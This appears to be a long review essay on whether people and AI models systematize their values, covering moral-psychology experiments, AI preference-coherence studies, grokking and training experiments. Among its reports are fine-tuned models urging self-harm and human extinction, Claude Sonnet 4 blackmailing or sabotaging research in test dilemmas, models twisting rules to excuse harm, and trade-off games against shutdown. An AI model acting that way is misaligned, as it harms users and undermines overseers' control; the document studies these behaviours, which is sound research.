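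After considering the dilemma, participants kept their judgment of the case but believed in the principle less, and the change lasted for several hours. One case was therefore enough to weaken a general belief, though a few hours is a short time for a change in values. Savage had done the opposite, keeping his rule and changing his judgment of the case. The participants' response resembles Pope's description of bargaining, in which older values can limit or veto a new principle. The change made their beliefs more consistent but probably less systematic, because they relied less on the one principle that covered many cases.

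People who back away from a principle when shown a counterexample may never have believed that it holds without exception. According to Lerner (2013), people often endorse universal statements that are false, such as "All ducks lay eggs". With a moment's thought, they would remember that male ducks don't. Similarly, someone who agrees that we should save as many lives as possible may mean only that this is usually right. The counterexample would then have changed her answer but not what she cared about. To find out, researchers could ask people to judge new cases before and after they see the counterexample. If their values had changed, their judgments of those cases should change too.

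In other experiments on moral persuasion, reasons and evidence changed people's views mainly by leading them to rely less on their intuitions. People who deliberated more tended to become more confident in their judgments rather than change them. The reduced reliance on intuitions fits well with Dai's suggestion that people sometimes treat stray intuitions as errors, but Horne and colleagues' participants trusted the intuition and doubted the principle. A coherence drive could explain why a person who notices a conflict gives something up, but to predict what she gives up, we would need to know how strongly she holds each commitment.

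### Tidying up, or obliging the experimenter?

People who are shown a conflict may think the experimenter wants them to remove it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by telling participants that there were no right answers and letting them leave conflicts alone. The control rules also show that participants weren't simply obeying every rule on the screen, but they don't rule out a more general pressure to be consistent. A participant who thinks the experimenter wants her answers to agree could correct her choices when she likes the rule and drop the rule when she doesn't. That would produce the same pattern as a coherence drive, including the similar rates of revision for standard and control rules.

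An online version of the experiment adds to this worry. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested the rule about mixing lotteries on 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 31% of conflicts and to fit the opposite rule in another 31%. They may have found the rule confusing and accepted whatever correction appeared on screen.

People who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to correct their choices than to drop the standard mixing rule (36% versus 17%). Those who did better were about equally likely to do either. If careful reflection led people toward general rules, we might expect the more reflective group to be the one that favored correcting its choices. The less reflective participants may have been unsure of their original choices and treated the rule as advice. One participant reported finding the rule-breaking choices the most troubling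 to make and switching them all to follow the rule. Such uncertainty might also explain why people took about 28 seconds to start correcting their choices but 41 seconds to start dropping the rule.

Obedience can't explain all of the results, because the content of the argument also seems to have mattered. In the experiment with 147 people, 53% of those who read Savage's argument followed it, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's. In a related test, people who read both arguments switched about as often as those who read only the one against their own choices. Herweg and colleagues also used more neutral language, calling the rules "choice assistants" and not telling people that their choices were inconsistent. Of the response patterns that involved a violation, up to 38% ended with someone both endorsing a rule and breaking it. That is close to the 37% of conflicts that Nielsen and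 Rehbeck's participants left alone, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

### Holding a number in mind

Cognitive load makes conflicts harder to notice and resolve. Researchers usually impose it by having people remember a long number or watch for a signal while they answer questions. If a motive for coherence works through deliberate thought, people under load should contradict themselves more.

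This prediction does little to help us tell a drive from a habit. Suppose a person's chance of resolving a conflict is her chance of noticing it, multiplied by the strength of her motive and by her skill at finding a solution. With nothing to distract her, she has a 90% chance of noticing and a skill of 0.8. She would then resolve 65% of conflicts if she had a drive with a strength of 0.9, and 36% if she had a learned habit with a strength of 0.5. If distraction halves both noticing and skill, these figures fall to 16% and 9%. Both fall by three quarters, so we can't use the proportional drop to tell which motive she has.

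A well-practiced habit might need hardly any working memory, just as an experienced driver can talk while changing gear. The habit would then still resolve 36% of conflicts under load, more than the drive would. But a person with a drive can also rely on practiced skills. Since load should also delay new compromises but not change a person's picture of the world, almost any result could fit at least two of the four accounts.

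*Economic Rationality under Cognitive Load* (2020), by Andreas Drichoutis and Rodolfo Nayga, tested whether cognitive load affects the consistency of people's choices. Participants divided budgets between options while holding a number in memory, and the researchers checked whether their choices satisfied GARP. The load made people worse at separate reasoning tasks but had no detectable effect on any measure of consistency, even though the sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

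People can therefore choose consistently when they have less capacity for reasoning. This fits Guzmán and colleagues' idea that a mental system weighs competing goods without conscious thought. The patients with amnesia shifted their rankings to match choices they couldn't remember, which also suggests that some adjustments don't require deliberate effort. However, people dividing a budget don't face a clash between two principles. The woman with the novelist friend might shop consistently while remembering a phone number and still be unable to work out what honesty requires of her.

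In *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* (2008), Joshua Greene and colleagues had participants read dilemmas about harming one person to save several while digits moved across the screen. Participants also had to press a button whenever they saw a 5. This second task slowed judgments in favor of causing the harm but not judgments against it, and it hardly changed how often people gave each answer. Greene and colleagues took the slowdown as evidence that judgments in favor of the harm, which they called utilitarian, depend more on controlled thought.

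Later studies tested whether cognitive load or time pressure changes the judgments themselves. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Gustav Tinghög and colleagues gave four dilemmas to more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither affected their answers. Paul Rehren (2024) combined studies that had used load, time limits and similar methods, with about 14,000 participants in total. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts, but it wasn't statistically significant. These results make it unlikely that load has a large effect on which answer people give. They are consistent with the original experiment, which found slower responses under load but little change in the answers.

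Even a large effect would tell us little about systematizing, because a single judgment can't show whether a person's values fit together. Someone can approve of sacrificing one person for five because the numbers seem compelling, without holding any general principle, and someone who refuses may be applying a strict principle against killing. Researchers would learn more by giving participants pairs of cases that the participants consider morally alike, such as the lever and pushing versions of the trolley problem for those who see no difference, and checking whether load makes their answers disagree more often. The effect might be small, since encouraging philosophers to reflect didn't make their judgments depend less on the order of the cases.

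### Paying to remove a conflict

Offering people a ready-made way to resolve a conflict would test whether they want to resolve it, regardless of whether they could work out how. Charging for it would show how strongly they want to. A participant would see two of her commitments side by side, with a plain explanation of why they clash. She could then pay a small sum to reconcile them, or keep the money and leave the conflict unresolved.

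Nielsen and Rehbeck came close to this when they asked people whether they would rather have $1 or be able to revise their choices. 46% preferred to revise for at least one rule. But participants might have hoped to win more money by switching lotteries, since the lotteries in a question typically differed by about $1.75 in average payoff. A better test would use commitments that don't affect participants' earnings. It would also offer some people the chance to pay to revise two compatible commitments, because people may like having another chance to decide. If 40% paid to revise a conflicting pair and 25% paid to revise a compatible one, the 15-point difference would be a rough measure of how many wanted to remove the conflict itself.

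Nobody should be able to see who pays. Each participant could receive an envelope containing a dollar and a description of her conflict, decide in private whether to resolve it, and put the envelope in a box with or without the money. The researchers would count the dollars without knowing who had left them. Someone who cares only about looking consistent would have no reason to pay, unless she wanted to look consistent to herself.

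Even this experiment couldn't show whether the motive was inborn or learned. To tell, the researchers would have to compare people whose past rewards they knew, or control those rewards from the beginning.

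## Do AI models have coherent values, and does coherence grow with capability?

Ngo and the shard theorists wanted to predict how AI systems would develop as well as explain people, so the values of trained models are evidence about their dispute. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, is also easier to question than a person. Researchers can ask it hundreds of thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, and it won't get tired or remember its earlier answers. They say a model prefers one outcome to another if it picks the first more often, which doesn't have to mean it wants anything.

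### Choosing between 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them answer "A" or "B" to show which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models always pick "A", or always "B", when they have no clear preference. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into an even split.

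They then looked for the set of scores that best fit each model's choices. An outcome's score varies around an average, μ, with a typical spread of σ. The model picks outcome x over outcome y with probability

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. Suppose a kayak has an average score of 1, a horse has an average score of 0, and σ² is 0.5 for each. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time. If the scores also predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them, the model's preferences are fairly coherent.

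Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Cycles became rarer as models did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted scores predicted more capable models' choices more accurately. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time.

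However, a model can rank outcomes consistently without having systematized its values. The fit used a separate average and spread for each of the 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers per model. If a model had systematized its values, a few principles should predict most of those numbers. Some do follow a simple rule. For many goods, the score for N units is close to a × ln(N) + b, so each doubling adds the same amount. But the scores also implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, even though it may deny valuing one country's people more when asked directly. Its choices were more consistent with each other than with the principle it professed. Someone who had systematized a concern for human life would have removed that discrepancy.

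### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting scores to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test, because real values should extend to new cases. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, and a better kayak to the first one, should also prefer the better kayak to the horse. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. People and another model checked the ladders, and 100 were kept. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each.

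This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often seven increasingly good versions of an outcome beat the same rival. A curve passes if it never falls, so it fails if one version wins 50% of the time and the next, better version wins 45%. The table shows results for six models that the researchers tested both with and without written reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | Curves that never fell, with reasoning | Curves with a clear rise, without reasoning | Curves with a clear rise, with reasoning |
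|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5.4 is the largest of the three OpenAI models, but the middle-sized Mini was the most coherent, with or without reasoning. Nano, the smallest, was more coherent with reasoning than GPT-5.4 was without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. They also suggest that distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.

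The last two columns complicate the conclusion about reasoning. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% never falls, so it passes even though the quality of the outcome made no difference to the model's choices. Ignoring quality may be reasonable in some comparisons, since saving a child's life should be chosen over even an excellent kayak. But a model can then score well just by being decisive. With reasoning, the share of curves with a clear rise fell in all six models, so part of the apparent gain may come from firmer choices between different kinds of outcome. The gain was also much larger in OpenAI's models. Reasoning added only 4 points for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron-3-Super, and it lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by 9.

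### Why the two tests disagree

When Ajayi and colleagues had models choose between two steps of the same ladder, meaning two versions of one outcome, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They made more mistakes when they had to compare each step with something unrelated.

Mazeika and colleagues' test was easier to pass because most outcomes on their list are far apart in value, whereas neighboring steps on a ladder are close together by design. Suppose three outcomes are evenly spaced and equally variable, and a model picks the better of two neighbors 99% of the time. Under the formula above, cycles will appear in about 1 in 10,000 sets of three. If the model picks the better neighbor only 60% of the time, cycles will appear in about 22% of sets, nearly as often as with random answers.

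A curve also fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way. If each step has a 95% chance of going the right way, independently of the others, the whole curve passes 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%, which was Mini's result with reasoning. GPT-5.4's 58.6% corresponds to about 91% per step. A model can therefore score low because of occasional small errors, even if its preferences mostly go the right way.

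The studies also covered different ranges of capability. Mazeika and colleagues included some very small models, which may have had trouble understanding the questions. Coherence could rise quickly among weak models and then depend more on how each company trains its stronger ones. Ajayi and colleagues' results fit this. An older Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

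### Trading points against shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests whether models make consistent trade-offs about things that might affect them. In its game, a model chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but choosing 3 brings a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power. The prompt gives the penalty's severity on a scale from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earns the model free time. The researchers tested eight models with six kinds of penalty or reward, for 48 combinations, and ran each one 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

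A coherent model might accept mild penalties and avoid severe ones. For example, if the log-odds of choosing 3 are 3 − 0.5 × severity, the model's switching point is a severity of 6, where it is equally likely to choose or avoid 3. The severity rating had a statistically significant effect in 23 combinations, and 15 had a switching point within the range. Mikaelson and colleagues judged only 5 combinations (10%) meaningfully coherent and detected no trade-off in 26.

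A model can make no trade-off in this game and still be coherent. The models were told that the goal was to maximize points, so one that always chooses 3 may be following instructions, and one that never risks deletion may be giving survival absolute priority. Either model could still rank all 500 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes without a cycle. The unstable transitions that the researchers found in 46% of combinations are better evidence of incoherence.

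### Later results

Research from the second half of 2026 mostly supports a link between capability and consistency. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models chose between tasks and then performed them. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). But some weak models strongly favored whichever option was in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 could easily be chance.

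*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports very few cycles in models' choices between investments. Its index of transitivity, where 1 means no cycles, ranged from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1 for OpenAI's most advanced models. But the models' preferences between two options depended on what else was available.

Newer models also answer questions about risk more consistently, and they are more risk-neutral, which means they value a gamble at its average payoff. To a risk-neutral model, a 50% chance of $100 is worth exactly $50, however the question is worded. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that models may increasingly be calculating this average. They were closer to risk-neutral when the calculation was easier, such as when they could reason step by step. If this explanation is right, they have become more consistent by learning a formula, without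 needing any motive to be consistent, and we should expect them to be less consistent where they don't use the formula.

Consistent answers to short questions may also be poor predictors of how models behave elsewhere. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred five small models' values from their decisions in everyday dilemmas. They then asked the models for longer answers that put arguments for the most important values first. The values inferred from the decisions correlated only weakly with those in the longer answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) treats the link between measured preferences and behavior as something to test. It cites earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

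Shard theory suggests that values will vary with context, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting a model is used in reshapes its measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that scores for GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed stable across seven languages and after long passages of unrelated software code. But there is no particular reason to expect a shard for honesty to become more or less active because a conversation is in French. A better test would compare the same model's preferences when it acts as a salesperson, a tutor and a therapist.

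### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the classic essay experiment on GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution, and then rated Putin as a leader. In the second of two experiments, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay in half of the 900 runs. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard units, where 0 is the average over all runs.

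| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's ratings moved toward the view in its essay, although the researchers had told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The gap between the two sides was about a third wider when GPT-4o had an apparent choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, didn't explain this. Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human drive for consistency, and even like a sense of self, though they think it is most likely a form of mimicry.

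Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reject this interpretation. A model produces each reply from the text already in the conversation, so praise for Putin makes further praise more likely. They repeated the first experiment in three ways and found that the ratings shifted even when the user supplied the essay. The model hadn't written anything about Putin in that case, so dissonance over its own conduct can't explain the shift. But they didn't repeat the comparison between choice and no choice. They regard the effect of choice as another example of slight changes in wording altering a model's output. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had described the effect as mimicry from the start, and that new data refuted the criticism.

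Free choice affected GPT-4o but made almost no difference to the students in the 2024 replication, so GPT-4o may have been imitating how psychologists describe people rather than how people behave. Its training text probably included many papers and textbooks reporting that people change their attitudes more after a free choice, and Lehr and colleagues used wording typical of those experiments. They could test this explanation by offering the choice in a form that no psychologist has used. The very large effect sizes are also hard to compare with human ones, because repeated runs of one model may vary much less than different students do.

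An imitated motive could still work like a real one. A model that reliably brought its attitudes into line with its conduct, on any subject and without further reward, would have a learned habit that had transferred very widely. But GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted to fit the last page of text, at the expense of everything else the model had learned about him. A motive to reconcile its values as a whole should have made that opinion more stable.

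Another way to look for a motive is to see whether models choose coherence when they can. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which models rated accounts of what they are, some of them incoherent. The models mostly preferred the coherent accounts, even when no matching coherent version was shown for comparison. The exceptions came mainly from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which were among the less capable models. This is closer to a preference for coherence than anything in the forced-choice studies, but a general preference for text that makes sense would produce the same result.

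### Where the coherence comes from

In most of these experiments, each question starts a new conversation, so the model never sees that two of its answers conflict. A drive that responds to noticed conflicts would therefore have no effect. Whatever makes the answers fit together must already be in the model before the experiment, and must come mostly from training.

If coherence rises with scale, the by-product account can explain it simply: a larger model learns a more accurate picture of the world, so it can evaluate outcomes more consistently even if nobody rewarded it for consistency. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the scores of more capable models resembled one another, probably because companies train them on much of the same text. The coherence-drive account doesn't predict that resemblance, since two models can each be perfectly consistent while valuing different things.

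Improvement with reasoning fits a drive somewhat better than a habit, because reasoning gives a model time to notice that its values clash. But it also gives the model time to apply a learned procedure, such as calculating an average payoff. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning helped least on subjects where models were least coherent. Reasoning raised the pass rate for curves about life and species from 68% to 89%, but barely changed it for curves about personal freedom (38% to 39%), where a drive for coherence should have had more inconsistency to correct. They suggest that reasoning brings out values a model already has, and that models reproduce human disagreement on contested subjects. This comparison rests on only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

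The learned-heuristic account predicts that coherence will depend on what training rewards. Nair and Wang found that models became modestly more consistent after companies trained them to follow instructions and give answers people like. In Ajayi and colleagues' experiment, a version of GLM-4.5 without this later training passed 10% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model when it answered without reasoning. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring, because the researchers calculated the unfinished model's results from its exact probabilities, which can dip slightly from one step to the next without changing which answer is more likely.

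Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly which answers they rewarded in training. GPT-5.4-Mini may be more coherent than GPT-5.4 because of distillation, as Ajayi and colleagues suggest, or because OpenAI rewarded different answers when it trained the two models. Outside researchers see a model only after training, when a broad learned habit may already look like a drive.

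## What can be learned from AI models whose training is known?

Researchers who train a network can choose every reward it gets, which nobody could do with a child. They can also train several copies that differ in only one respect, and look inside the networks to see how they work. Few of these researchers have tried to find out why minds systematize their values, but their experiments show how far a lesson can spread beyond the situations in which a network learned it.

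### The mouse in the maze

The maze-running AI that Pope described on AXRP was an early test of shard theory. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the 3.5-million-parameter network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes. It got a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Turner's group then studied what the network did when the cheese was somewhere else.

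Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was near the corner and when it was near the fork, measured both along the path and in a straight line.

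Straight-line distance is the most interesting of the three because a mouse that only minimized the time to reach the cheese would respond to the length of the path, not to how close the cheese looked through the walls. Turner had predicted from shard theory that visual closeness would matter separately, because a shard should be most active in situations like those in which reward shaped it. But the evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two distances. In a second batch of mazes, the team could predict the mouse's behavior just as well without straight-line distance. The mouse also got the cheese more often when the fork was farther from the corner, which was the opposite of what the team expected. They suspected a flaw in the statistical method.

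Mini and colleagues also found 11 places in the network that tracked the position of the cheese. By raising one of 32,768 numbers, they could often draw the mouse to a spot they chose. An earlier post by the team, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, described subtracting the pattern of activity that cheese produced. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. A reader objected that these parts of the network might only record where the cheese is, which is closer to a belief than a motive. Turner replied that any motive in a network must ultimately consist of simple parts that don't look like motives.

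The team concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, rather than one wrong goal. They had expected to find one goal of reaching the cheese and another of reaching the corner, but the behavior was more complicated, and in some mazes the mouse went to neither. They also hadn't worked out how the parts of the network combine to produce a decision, which the bargaining account would need to explain.

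The cheese and the corner were always in nearly the same place during training, so the network never learned to choose between them. Shard theory can therefore explain why it was still inconsistent about them afterward. But this inconsistency is only weak evidence against a coherence drive. The network has no memory from one step to the next and can't think about its goals, so it couldn't have noticed a conflict between them.

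### Grokking

Ngo based his idea of systematization on a different kind of experiment, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, learns the general rule behind them. This is called grokking, and in *Value systematization* he sums up his idea as "grokking values".

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this delayed generalization in *Grokking*, using small networks that were learning arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division on a clock with 97 hours. On a clock with 7 hours, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which wraps around to 3. The researchers showed the network half of the table, with each number as a meaningless symbol, and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, the network correctly answered nearly all the examples it had seen, but it was still guessing on the rest. It improved little on those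 until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

The change was less sudden than it looked. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes how researchers analyzed the inner workings of a network that had learned addition on such a clock and traced the rule as it formed. According to a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the rule develops gradually while test scores are still poor, and the network then loses the parts that stored the memorized answers.

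Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to weight decay, a common technique that penalizes a network for having large parameters. Training then tries to minimize

prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the size of the penalty. A network needs larger parameters to memorize more examples, but a general rule costs the same however many examples it covers. Suppose, to simplify, that memorizing costs 1 unit per example and the rule costs 500. With 2,000 examples, the rule is cheaper, so training gradually strengthens it at the expense of the memorized answers. With 200 examples, memorizing is cheaper. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already found the rule would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough set of examples. It did, and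 they called this "ungrokking".

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in their million-step example. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which grokking occurs without weight decay. Something similar happens outside arithmetic. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues' *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that language models generalized five kinds of grammatical pattern only some time after being trained on examples of them.

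Ngo's comparison rests on the standard explanation of grokking, that deep learning favors simple solutions that generalize well. He thinks an AI's values might become simpler for the same reason. But this pressure comes from the learning process and doesn't require the network to have any motive for simplicity. In ungrokking, the network lost a general rule even though nobody had shown it a case where the rule failed. An agent that cared about general rules would have had no reason to give this one up. Further training could also erase such a motive, but the penalty on large parameters explains the result without one.

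Researchers could look for a motive by freezing a trained model's parameters, showing it a conflict between two of its values, and seeing whether it tries to resolve the conflict. A training pressure can't act while the parameters are fixed, but a motive can still affect what the model does.

Ngo mostly describes systematization as something that training does to a model, but he adds that a model might sometimes take an active part. For example, it might reason about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and training might then build its conclusions into its parameters. Training could also give a model a motive to systematize that it didn't have before. Ngo imagines developers who reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts. The AI may then learn a heuristic of favoring intentions that are quick to explain.

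### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on many unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it didn't happen when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore seems to have depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as on its flaws.

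One explanation is that general bad behavior is easier to learn than bad behavior confined to one subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Soligo and colleagues that reached this conclusion using measures of efficiency and stability. This finding suggests a pressure like the one behind grokking, since a model that behaves badly only when it writes code has to learn both the bad behavior and where it applies. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how quickly it learned at each stage. They found no version that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better on other subjects.

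Emergent misalignment shows that wide transfer happens, at least in language models. This helps the learned-heuristic account, which depends on wide transfer to explain much of the evidence for a drive.

It is less clear that the models' values changed deeply. Companies train models to be safe after the models have learned from a huge collection of text, and new training may simply weaken the effects of that safety training. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers produced more misalignment on other subjects, but even training on the most upvoted answers produced some.

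Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each trained on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behavior could misbehave in very different ways. If narrow training had given them all a single principle, such as doing harm wherever possible, we would expect them to be more alike. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training affects behavior more broadly.

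The effect can also be fragile. In experiments described in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers corrected for the length of the responses in the training data and could then make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. This doesn't suggest that the models had reorganized their values around a new principle. Before the correction, a few good examples had seemed to undo the damage almost at once, but that result depended largely on response length.

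### Values and surface features

Models can also learn something shallower than the examples were meant to convey. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models a series of choices by an imaginary user. In one version, the user always preferred an AI that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was fair and used informal language. Either the value or the style could explain these choices. The researchers then swapped the styles, so the AI that avoided harm was informal, and asked the models which AI the user would prefer.

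The models followed the value only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Telling them to follow the value raised the figure to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. They did no better after 40 examples than after 5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The result shows that the easiest pattern to pick up may have nothing to do with morality. It doesn't show which values the models would acquire in training, because these were models from 2024 and 2025 predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt. The examples also supported both readings equally, so going by style wasn't unreasonable. Pressure toward simple solutions could make a model's values more superficial or narrower. Ngo gives the example of an AI that values acquiring resources. If its later training involves only one resource, money, and money is the simpler thing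 to value, it may end up caring only about money.

### Teaching the reasons

Developers can influence which pattern a model learns by explaining the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by valuing affordability, and the other's by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy went on to favor cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had less effect without the training on cheese.

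The same examples can therefore lead to different values, depending on what a model has already learned about the reasons for them. This fits the shard theorists' view that the effect of a reward depends on what the learner believes about it. But it also means a list of past rewards isn't enough to predict a model's values.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples with training on reasons in a more serious setting. In fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users about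 their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

Explaining the reasons for rules can make a lesson spread, but so can adding more detailed rules. Li and colleagues gave models a few rules and found that some reinterpreted them to excuse harmful acts. One model did this 20% of the time. Adding the reasons for the rules cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead cut it to 12%.

How broadly a model applies a value thus depends partly on how its developers teach it. But in these experiments the researchers supplied the principles, so the models didn't have to look for any, and they weren't rewarded for resolving conflicts. Similarly, if a teacher had given the woman with the novelist friend her welfare principle, we couldn't tell from her using it whether she had wanted one.

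### Building in a conflict

Researchers could test this more directly by giving models values that can conflict and controlling whether the models are ever rewarded for resolving the conflict. They could start with identical copies of one model and teach every copy two values in each of 20 domains. As an editor, the model would earn rewards for honesty in some tasks and for kindness in others. As a gardener, it would earn rewards for planting native species in some tasks and for keeping something in bloom all year in others. At this stage, the two values would never conflict.

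The researchers would then divide the copies into three groups and give them all the same clashes in 10 of the domains. One group would never earn a reward for resolving a clash. Another would earn rewards in a single domain for finding a broader principle that covered both values and following it in later cases. The third would earn the same rewards in all 10. The researchers would make up the difference in total rewards by rewarding something unrelated, such as correct spelling.

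Next, they would stop training the models and test them in the 10 untouched domains. They would show each model two of its own choices, an explanation of why they clashed and a ready-made principle that reconciled them. The model could adopt the principle, make an exception or leave the clash unresolved. Adopting the principle would use up something that training had taught it to value, such as part of the gardener's budget for plants. As in the proposed test with people, some offers would concern choices that didn't clash. They would then test whether a model that had adopted a principle followed it in new cases.

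Finally, the researchers would resume training without rewarding the models for resolving clashes, and repeat the test periodically. Training has to resume because a habit can't fade while a model's weights are fixed.

| | No rewards for systematizing | Rewards in one domain | Rewards in 10 domains | After the rewards stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence drive | Models often pay to resolve clashes in untouched domains | About the same | About the same | Little change |
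| Learned heuristic | Models rarely pay | They pay mainly in similar domains | They pay in most domains | They pay less and less often |
| Bargaining | Models pay where their existing values gain more than the cost | About the same | About the same | Little change |
| By-product | Models rarely pay, though their values may become simpler as they learn more about the world | About the same | About the same | Little change |

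Suppose models accept 10% of the pointless offers. If they pay to resolve 12% of clashes when they were never rewarded for systematizing, 15% when they were rewarded in one domain and 60% when they were rewarded in 10, they have learned a habit that spreads only after varied training. If the figures are 55%, 57% and 60%, a drive is the better explanation.

A pressure in training could simplify the models' values even if the models never gave anything up to resolve conflicts between those values. To check, researchers could train extra copies with stronger weight decay and see whether a few principles predict more of the copies' choices than of the originals'.

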